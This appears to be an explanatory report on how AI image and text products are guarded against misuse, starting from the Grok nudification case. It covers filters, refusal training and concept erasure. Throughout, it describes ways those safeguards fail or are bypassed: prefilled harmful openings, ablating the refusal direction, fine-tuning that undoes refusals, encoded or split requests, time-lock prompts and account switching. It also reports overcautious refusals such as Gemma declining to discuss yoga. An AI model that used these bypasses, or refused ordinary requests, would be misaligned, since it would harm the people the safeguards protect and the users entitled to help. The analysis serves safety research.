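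Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no finding yet. Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed an unrelated weakness in how it kept pornography from children. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

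EU law has a similar gap. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and announced an investigation on 26 January. But the Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms, applies to X and did not cover Grok's own website and apps, according to AI Forensics. It warned that this encouraged regulatory arbitrage, with the harmful capability staying available wherever the rules were weaker. The strictest safeguards did appear on Grok's public X account, which regulators could reach most easily, but the images there were also the most visible and embarrassing to X, so the law may not have been the reason. AI Forensics saw another possible way to address Grok's risks in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI had signed its safety chapter, which commits companies to identify risks including nonconsensual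 intimate images.

Other governments acted faster or asked for different things. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, though Indonesia later lifted its block. On 14 January, California's attorney general began investigating whether xAI had broken state law. India's technology ministry ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance, fix any shortcomings and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. If the government published that report, it might answer the question X's announcement left open.

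*Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes lawsuits that xAI was also facing in three US states by November 2026. A woman in Wisconsin alleges that someone used Grok to make sexually explicit images of her from a photograph taken when she was 14. A group in Tennessee is suing over naked images made from school photographs. xAI denies responsibility in these cases and says that users generated the images. This argument addresses who gave the instructions but not the model's ability to carry them out. The third case, a proposed national class action in California, concerns how the model acquired its abilities. A survivor of childhood sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of that abuse.

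## Filters on requests and outputs

X and xAI never explained how their "technological measures" against undressing worked, but a filter would have been the quickest to add. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that installing a filter is far cheaper than retraining a model. The lower cost matters most when someone finds a new jailbreak (an input that gets a product to do what its safeguards should prevent) after the product is in use.

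### How a filter decides what to block

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. It takes almost no computing power to run, but it misses any wording that isn't on the list, and a list that includes "naked" would also block a request for a picture of a naked flame.

Other filters compare meanings by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text or a picture, and things with similar content get similar numbers. If a is the embedding of the request and b is the embedding of a forbidden idea, the filter calculates

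similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 when the two have much the same content and close to 0 when they have little in common. The filter blocks anything that scores above a chosen value, called the threshold. This can catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss. But the filter recognises topics better than intentions, so a request to cover up nudity in a photograph may score about the same as a request to add it.

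A language model acting as a judge can often tell those two requests apart because it receives both the company's policy and the full instruction. OpenAI's image product has such a check. A judge is slower and costs more to run than the simpler filters, and clever wording can mislead it, as with any language model.

An output classifier works on the finished text or image. It might score a picture 0.93 for nudity, for example, and a product with a threshold of 0.8 would withhold it. Video needs more checks. In the system card for its video generator *Sora 2*, OpenAI describes running safety models on the frames, a transcript of the audio and written descriptions of the scenes.

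According to *InGuard* (2026), most image classifiers run only after the last denoising step, so the company pays to generate even the pictures it withholds. *InGuard* also describes an experimental system, FlowGuard, that inspects pictures during generation and stops the unsafe ones early.

An output filter checks the picture itself, so it can detect nudity however the user worded the request. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* covers a 2026 investigation in which researchers made small changes to harmless prompts and got graphic violence and sexualised images from ChatGPT. The prompts didn't explicitly ask for either, so a prompt filter had little to detect. An output classifier could have examined the violent images themselves, although OpenAI's checks evidently let some of them through.

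The advantage is smaller for text, because a user can ask a language model to disguise its answer, and the classifier then has to recognise the disguise. Someone who wants a convincing photograph usually can't do this, because the model's output has to look like a photograph, and the classifier checks that same output.

Neither kind of filter changes the model's weights, so switching it off restores the old behaviour at once, and the restoration ratio is practically zero. The friction a filter adds depends on how often it fails.

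### What 99% means at scale

Suppose a hypothetical image editor receives one million forbidden requests and fifty million lawful ones. Its output classifier catches 99% of the forbidden attempts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful edits. The classifier then lets 10,000 forbidden pictures through and blocks 250,000 lawful edits, so about one block in five is a mistake.

If only 100,000 of the requests were forbidden, the same classifier would make 99,000 correct blocks and the same 250,000 wrong ones, so most blocks would be mistakes. The real numbers can be much larger. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* gives OpenAI's own count of more than 3 billion images a week. An error rate of 0.5% on that many lawful images would wrongly block about 15 million a week.

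Researchers call the 99% in this example recall and the 0.5% the false positive rate. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a test of image safety that goes beyond obviously harmful pictures, compares detectors on both because either is easy to improve if the other is ignored. For example, a classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall, but it also blocks every harmless request.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The figures in this table are invented too:

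| Threshold | Forbidden attempts caught | Forbidden pictures that get through | Lawful edits wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (strict) | 99.8% | 2,000 | 1,500,000 (3%) |
| Middle | 99% | 10,000 | 250,000 (0.5%) |
| High (lenient) | 95% | 50,000 | 25,000 (0.05%) |

Only a better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Choosing between the rows means deciding how many wrongful blocks to accept to stop one more forbidden picture. If the forbidden pictures are nudified photographs, each of those 10,000 has a victim, which is a good reason to choose a lower threshold than for something like cartoon violence.

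Researchers face the same choice with NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the detector's threshold at 0.8, above the default, because lower settings raise too many false alarms. *VisualErase* (2026) found many false alarms at 0.45 and adopted a stricter rule that counts a picture only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy. In a check on 83 pictures, the rule raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. That suits researchers who want to avoid overstating an attack's success, but missing about a fifth of the explicit pictures would be a serious problem for a company trying to protect people in photographs.

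### Trying again

A user whose request fails can try again. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the 99% classifier, p is 1%. The chance of success reaches about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100.

However, attempts are rarely independent. A classifier that rejects a picture will normally reject the identical picture again. Suppose one forbidden request in ten has a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt, and the other nine have no chance. The average chance of success on a single attempt is still 1%, but the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only about 10%, because nine of the ten requests never get through.

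*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats a jailbreak attempt's chance of success as an unknown that varies from request to request. Measurements suggest that it does vary. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), earlier researchers made repeated jailbreak attempts on a set of prompts and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank as a power of the number of attempts. If every prompt had been equally easy to jailbreak, the negative logarithm would have shrunk exponentially, which is much faster.

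A single attack success rate is a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will get through. A tester also needs to know how many attempts each user gets, and whether the filter blocked the failed requests by chance or would block them every time.

### Filters for images since 2022

When Stability AI publicly released Stable Diffusion in 2022, the download included an output filter with almost no explanation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code what it did. The filter used OpenAI's CLIP model to turn each finished picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for a picture and its caption. It then compared this embedding with 17 stored embeddings of "sensitive concepts" and blacked out the picture if its similarity to any of them exceeded that concept's threshold. The filter lowered these thresholds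 when a picture came close to any of three other embeddings, which turned out to represent depictions of children.

The developers had published the filter's 17 concepts only as numbers, and later said that this was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of them exactly by testing candidate words. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter didn't block violence or gore, even in pictures of children. It also missed about half of the explicit pictures made from one ordinary written prompt. Getting past it this way took no special access and very little skill. The filter judged each picture as a whole, so Rando and colleagues suggested checking the parts of a picture separately.

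The filter also produced some odd false positives. A request for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit triggered it in 8 of 15 attempts, but the same request never did when Trump was replaced with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

Newer classifiers match human labels more often. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three classifiers on 400 generated images that two people had labelled safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the agreed labels on 59.0% of the images, a research classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a tool called Moderation API on 89.2%. These rates count missed harm and false alarms together, so 89.2% could come from either a strict classifier or a lenient one. Coverage also remains a problem. *InGuard* notes that common image classifiers look for different things, and that a company worried about gore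 or copyrighted characters has to test or adapt them for that purpose.

A whole product can filter better than one classifier. In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports testing the product with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, 10.4% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the company's checks blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. The checks therefore stopped about 99.4% of the prompts that didn't end in a safe picture. With the previous version, 2.07% of the prompts produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

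These results are good, but they have important limits. The prompts were a fixed set, whereas a real attacker changes approach after each failure. OpenAI labelled the results automatically, and some labels may be wrong. The tables also don't show how often lawful use was wrongly blocked.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thorough public tests of filters concern text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, trained to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks requests and the other checks answers.

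The training starts with a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what isn't, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes large numbers of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers translate and rephrase these, add known jailbreak styles and use the results as training examples. If the company changes its rules, it can edit the constitution and generate new examples. After every word or part of a word, the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, and it can cut the answer off.

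Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

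But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with a broader list of harmless topics and new thresholds, and ran automated tests on chemical weapons questions. Jailbreak attempts succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 86% with refusal training alone. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. People asking legitimate chemistry questions had more trouble than the average user.

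In that study, people spent thousands of hours attacking a version that was too strict to use, while the more practical version was tested only with automated attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports human attacks on several versions that refuse very few ordinary requests. Attackers had beaten the older design by splitting up a request or disguising the answer, so that neither classifier had enough information to detect the attack. The exchange classifier that replaced them checks the answer together with the request.

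This cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper check in front. The cheap check is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers that the guarded model is already producing as it writes. The probe multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. In an example with Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word or word-part, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only the 5.5% or so of exchanges that score high go on to the full classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

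final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Running cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
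| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The reduction in cost is very large, but the improvement in security is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. Even if the final system were as vulnerable as the oldest one in the table, there would be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries.

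Much of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% may not come from the new architecture, because the older design refused only 0.073% of requests once Cunningham and colleagues had adjusted its thresholds. Some of the refused requests were presumably real attempts to get forbidden material, which would make the rate of wrongful refusals even lower.

Outside the bounty programme, expert attackers found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguising attacks on a test of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

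It is hard to say how far this applies to nudification. Someone trying to make a weapon needs many correct answers in a row, whereas someone who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one picture. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power). A filter that fails 5% of the time might therefore be quite useful against weapon-makers but still let through a great many nudified photographs.

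### The argument that no filter can be complete

Some researchers think that filters have a deeper problem, which better training can't solve. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give an argument about output filters with four premises:

1. The filter has to judge what an output means, and not just which words it contains.
2. Forbidden material is still forbidden when it is in code, as long as the recipient can decode it.
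3. The model can follow instructions to put its answer into any such code.
4. The filter can't know which codes the user is able to undo.

For any harmless-looking text, some encoding would turn a forbidden text into exactly that text. The filter therefore can't rule out that the text is an encoded forbidden answer, so it can guarantee that nothing forbidden gets through only by blocking everything.

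The logic is sound, but the premises assume more than they seem to. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, though they expect tools such as code interpreters to fix that. Premise 4 is easier to challenge, because an exchange classifier receives the user's instructions as well as the answer, so it may well have the code. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such a filter, and use a different argument for it. When the instructions amount to a computer program, a filter may have to work out what the program does. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, states that no method can do this for every program. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but antivirus companies have struggled with the practical version of the problem for decades.

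Their last argument, which doesn't depend on codes, is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that checks one conversation at a time won't flag any of them. The user has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together, which rules out many novices. The method also works poorly for getting a nudified photograph, because the forbidden part is the finished picture.

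Later work attributes the difficulty to the filter's limited computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a prompt filter runs much faster than the model it protects and has no access to the model's internals. The first assumption is realistic, since a filter as powerful as the model would need about as much computation to run and would raise the same worries about misuse. The paper also assumes that innocent users send a wide variety of prompts, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take at least a certain amount of computation to solve.

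An attacker can hide a request in such a puzzle if the model has time to solve it and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that, for some language models, no fast filter can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. Quanta's article goes further than the theorem, concluding that the result should hold for every filter-based system, now and in future. The proof constructs a particular model, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

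They have some practical support. In October 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, researchers inspired by the proof exploited the same gap in computing power with a much simpler method that needed no real cryptography, and obtained forbidden answers from Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok using only prompts. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) similarly attributes many jailbreaks to filters having to make fast, shallow decisions about a model that can reason at length.

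Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for output filters, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The result concerns outputs whose harm is hard to recognise, which limits what the theory implies for image products. They say an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Nudity is usually visible in a picture, but the picture doesn't show whether the person consented, which is the difficulty xAI faced with Grok.

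The theorem about prompt filters also assumes that the filter works from outside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticizes today's external guard models for getting no information about what happens inside the main model. The probes in Anthropic's newer system do use that information, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They may still be incomplete, but showing that would require a different proof.

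*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) extends the argument about undecidable problems to filters that are themselves language models. It concludes that, for some policies, engineering cannot remove the trade-off between blocking too much and letting too much through. It also states that this doesn't make guardrails ineffective.

An impossibility proof concerns whether any input can get through a filter, but a company also has to care about how many do. In the invented example, the classifier cuts a million forbidden pictures to 10,000. If a bypass takes 30 hours of expert work, nearly everyone who would have typed one sentence will give up, at least until someone publishes the bypass. The company can then update a hosted filter the same day, while the proof doesn't account for how long a bypass keeps working. The company also has a record of every blocked attempt.

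### Detecting the account instead of the request

Those records let a company act on patterns, such as repeated blocked attempts. Suppose again that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, and that the company bans an account after five blocked attempts. A user then has about a 5% chance of getting a forbidden picture before the ban, compared with 63% for someone who can make 100 attempts.

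Lawful users can also be blocked repeatedly. With a wrongful-block rate of 0.5%, someone who makes 200 edits has only about a 0.4% chance of reaching five blocks if the mistakes are independent, but often they won't be. For example, a swimwear shop whose photographs trigger the classifier one time in ten would expect its fifth block after about 50 edits. Such a shop needs human review or a working appeals process much more than a typical user does.

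OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect continuing misuse of its image models for biological weapons, and suspends some of the accounts involved. Anthropic bans accounts for many more kinds of violation. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to its January figures. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. These totals don't measure how well Anthropic catches people trying to get past its filters, because it also bans accounts for reasons such as being opened from an unsupported country (Anthropic, *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*).

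Combining evidence helps in tests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) simulated cyberattackers who spread their work over many conversations, hidden in a much larger volume of harmless traffic. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a monitor that pooled evidence across conversations caught 65.8% of the misuse, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor. About a third of the misuse still went undetected.

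A monitor can also fail badly if it adds up the wrong signal. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one that kept a running score of how harmful each message in a conversation appeared. Out of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor flagged 12.1% of those and 15.1% of the others, so it was slightly more likely to raise an alarm when no jailbreak had succeeded. The attackers' individual messages were polite and harmless and added almost nothing to the score.

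All of this depends on the company recognising a returning user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a determined attacker could switch between accounts, although the switching itself may be unusual enough to detect. It suggests making disposable accounts harder to get, for example through stronger identity or payment checks. In the invented example, a user who wants 100 attempts needs about 20 accounts. Getting them is a small nuisance if each account requires only an email address, but much harder if each requires a different verified payment card.

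## Training a model to refuse

Refusal training changes the model's weights, unlike filters and account bans, which work from outside the model. But it may leave the model's ability to produce the refused answer almost untouched, because the training rewards only the refusal.

### What the training rewards

Before refusal training, a language model has learned to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. The company collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal written by a person or another model. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce

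loss = −log P(refusal | request)

where P is the probability the model gives to that refusal. This doesn't take many examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that gave harmful answers to 6.2% and 7.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. After training on 256 safety examples, both were at 0%.

Companies usually add a second stage of training based on comparing replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. Preference optimisation instead uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. A refusal counts as the better reply to a harmful request.

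Both stages score only the reply, so a model that refuses scores equally well whether or not it contains the information needed to answer. The training objective therefore doesn't require removing that information. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found traces of harmful material remaining in models' internal activity after this kind of training.

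Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain the problem with some simple arithmetic. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest | its first token)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer on its own is the probability that it starts the answer multiplied by the probability that it finishes the answer once started. If training reduces the first probability to 0, the product is 0 even when the second is 1. Such a model would never start the harmful answer, but it would always finish one that something else had started.

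### The first few words

Some real models in 2024 came close to that extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues compared its predictions with those of the same model before safety training and found the two differed mainly over the first few tokens of a harmful answer.

The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its replies had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, with no change to the weights. Conversely, the safety-trained model gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when its reply had to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it had to begin with the first 40. This bypass needs no further training and costs almost nothing, but it requires control over how the reply begins. Anyone running an open-weight model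 has that control, and some hosted services have offered it.

Ordinary training does little to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun one. People rarely write examples in which the model starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

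*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this finding mathematically for example-based training and a common form of preference optimisation. Under its assumptions, the training signal is weak at later positions, so the model can still continue a long enough opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current language models as having this weakness.

### One direction, or several

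As a language model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern across those numbers that can be strongly or weakly present. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and in each they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

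Someone who has the weights can make the first change permanent. For a model with 70 billion weights, this took less than $5 of computing. It required no examples of harmful answers, so whatever the model wrote afterwards came from knowledge it already had. The restoration ratio is close to zero. The edit also did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% on a broad knowledge test before the edit and 79.8% after it.

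The results varied more on harmful requests. The edited Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4% of them when given its default safety instructions, and 62.9% without them. But anyone running the model can leave the instructions out. For open-weight models, refusal training therefore sets a default that one skilled person can remove, and everyone else can then download the edited model. Arditi and colleagues thought their method added little to the risk, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples).

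Later research has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. Under a successful jailbreak, a model may still register internally that a request is harmful while answering it.

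*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although strengthening any of them had a similar effect on behaviour. Removing a direction left other components of refusal in place. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one, while the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it at the layer tested and appeared most strongly in later layers. An edit based on one direction may therefore miss some refusals. This is evidence that the switch for refusal is more complicated than a single direction, not that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

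### What further training undoes

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, even when nobody intends that effect. In the table, as harmful answers increase, refusals fall by roughly the same amount.

| Model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmless examples | 6.2% | 75.4% |
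| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmless examples | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmless examples, using LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 harmless examples, using LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |

The first row comes from Qi and colleagues, whose attack took six training steps. The others come from Guo and colleagues, who used ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. Extra refusal training beforehand didn't prevent the collapse. A version of Llama-3.1-8B first trained on about 10,000 refusals went from 0% to 59.6%.

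However, Guo and colleagues' standard fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop a developer would probably notice. LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights, left both the knowledge score and the refusals almost intact after training on 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, refusals were much better preserved in Qwen, where 9.1% of answers were harmful, than in Llama.

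How much safety a model loses also depends on the fine-tuning data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems, harmful answers rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%, but with a summarising dataset they rose to 23.4%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that maths training substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, even with LoRA. Fine-tuning on harmless data is clearly a risk, but the size of that risk can't be given as a single figure.

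Refusals also come back easily. After the 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring harmful answers down to 0%. In another test, they copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the start of a reply, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. The fine-tuned model evidently still detected harmful requests, but this no longer controlled its reply.

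A company that offers fine-tuning on a hosted model can inspect customers' training data, but *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites an attack by Halawi and colleagues in which every example looked innocent. The company can also restrict the training itself. Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of a reply. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the limit. The model still learned a harmless database task almost as well as it did without the limit. Nobody can impose that restriction on a person who has downloaded the weights.

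### Deeper refusals

Shallow refusal comes partly from the training examples, so better examples reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the retrained model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. The success rate of automatically optimised jailbreaks fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, and fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid the refusals. The model became slightly less useful in general, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

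*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gets a deeper effect by training in stages. It measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer is than in a model without safety training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average difference in log probability rose from 3.3 to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, the tokens went from about 27 times less likely to about 8,000 times less likely.

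Other methods make the decision to refuse more deliberate. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the conversation before it replies, which spreads the effect of safety training across the assessment instead of concentrating it in the first tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm persists throughout a reply, so software can use it to trigger a refusal partway through. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues train the model so that its internal activity on toxic text resembles its activity on harmless text. Their method is closer to unlearning, and they tested it only on small models.

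### Refusing on behalf of an image model

In many image products, the refusal comes from a language model that decides whether to call the image model. OpenAI called this the first line of defence when it launched GPT‑4o's image generator.

The main advantage is that a language model can consider the whole conversation, including any statement about consent. It can decline when a user says that the person in a photograph hasn't agreed, and help with a medical illustration that a nudity filter might block. It can't check whether the person has agreed, so a user's claim that they have should count for less. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour describes a move away from blanket refusals towards a more precise approach.

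Some evidence suggests that products can make these distinctions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, gave image editors from Google and OpenAI the same unsafe pictures with different instructions. Both editors allowed about 80% of requests to blur or tone down the content, but one allowed only 13% of harmful requests and the other 18%. The test covered whole systems, so filters may explain much of the difference.

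Refusal training also costs little to run. It needs no second model, whereas Anthropic's early classifiers added 23.7% to running costs, and a refused request saves the cost of making a picture. The larger cost is to users with legitimate requests. OpenAI tested its GPT‑4o image product with filters alone, and then with the language model's refusals added:

| Test prompts | Forbidden output, filters only | Forbidden output, refusals added | Allowed requests refused, filters only | Allowed requests refused, refusals added |
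|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| From human testers, erotic content only | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, refusals stopped about a third of the forbidden output that the filters missed, but wrongful refusals more than doubled. The improvement on erotic content was about three prompts out of 364.

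A model can also learn to draw something safe instead of refusing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with adversarial prompts and found that, before filtering, 22.0% of the pictures made in the ordinary mode broke its rules, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which has this training. After filtering, the rates were almost equal, at about 0.9% and 0.8%, because the filters missed a larger share of the thinking mode's forbidden pictures. The training would matter more in a product with weaker filters.

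A model can also learn to refuse requests that use a particular word while remaining able to draw what the word names. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers took models that handle both text and images and trained them to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models refused most requests that mentioned "feet", but only one ever refused when the request used the rare expression "secondary balance units" instead.

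*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models that accept text and images, and found that refusal depended mainly on the text. In one model, adding a harmful image to a harmful request reduced the refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. This weakness may matter less for nudification, where the photograph is usually harmless and the instruction reveals the purpose.

A language model can refuse only the requests that reach it. If a developer's software sends prompts straight to the image model, the language model can't refuse them, though the provider's filters may still apply. A downloaded image model may lack those filters too. Yang and colleagues ran Alibaba's open-weight Qwen image editor on their own machines and sent it 5,940 requests, a third of them with harmful instructions, and it refused none. Alibaba's hosted version, built on the same model, never explicitly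 refused either, but it returned errors for 6.8% of the requests, including 61.9% of those involving unsafe sexual pictures.

Yang and colleagues checked whether the editor returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful, so the downloaded model may have carried out some of the harmful instructions badly or not at all. Any such failure would come from the limits of what the model can draw, because it had no working refusal. To block harmful edits in a downloaded model, a developer has to change the image model itself.

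## Erasing a concept from an image model

Concept erasure edits an already trained image model, which costs far less than training a new one on cleaner pictures. Researchers have developed and tested it mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image generator that is small by current standards and so cheap to experiment on.

### Training the model away from a word

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), published in 2023, uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other is trained. At each training step, the program gives the frozen copy a noisy picture and gets two noise estimates from it, one with the concept's name as the prompt and one with no prompt. It then calculates

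target = ε₀(z_t) − η × [ε₀(z_t, c) − ε₀(z_t)]

where z_t is the noisy picture at step t, c is the concept's name, ε₀(z_t, c) is the frozen copy's estimate with that name as the prompt, ε₀(z_t) is its estimate without a prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training adjusts the other copy to reduce

loss = |ε(z_t, c) − target|²

where ε(z_t, c) is that copy's own estimate when the prompt is the concept's name.

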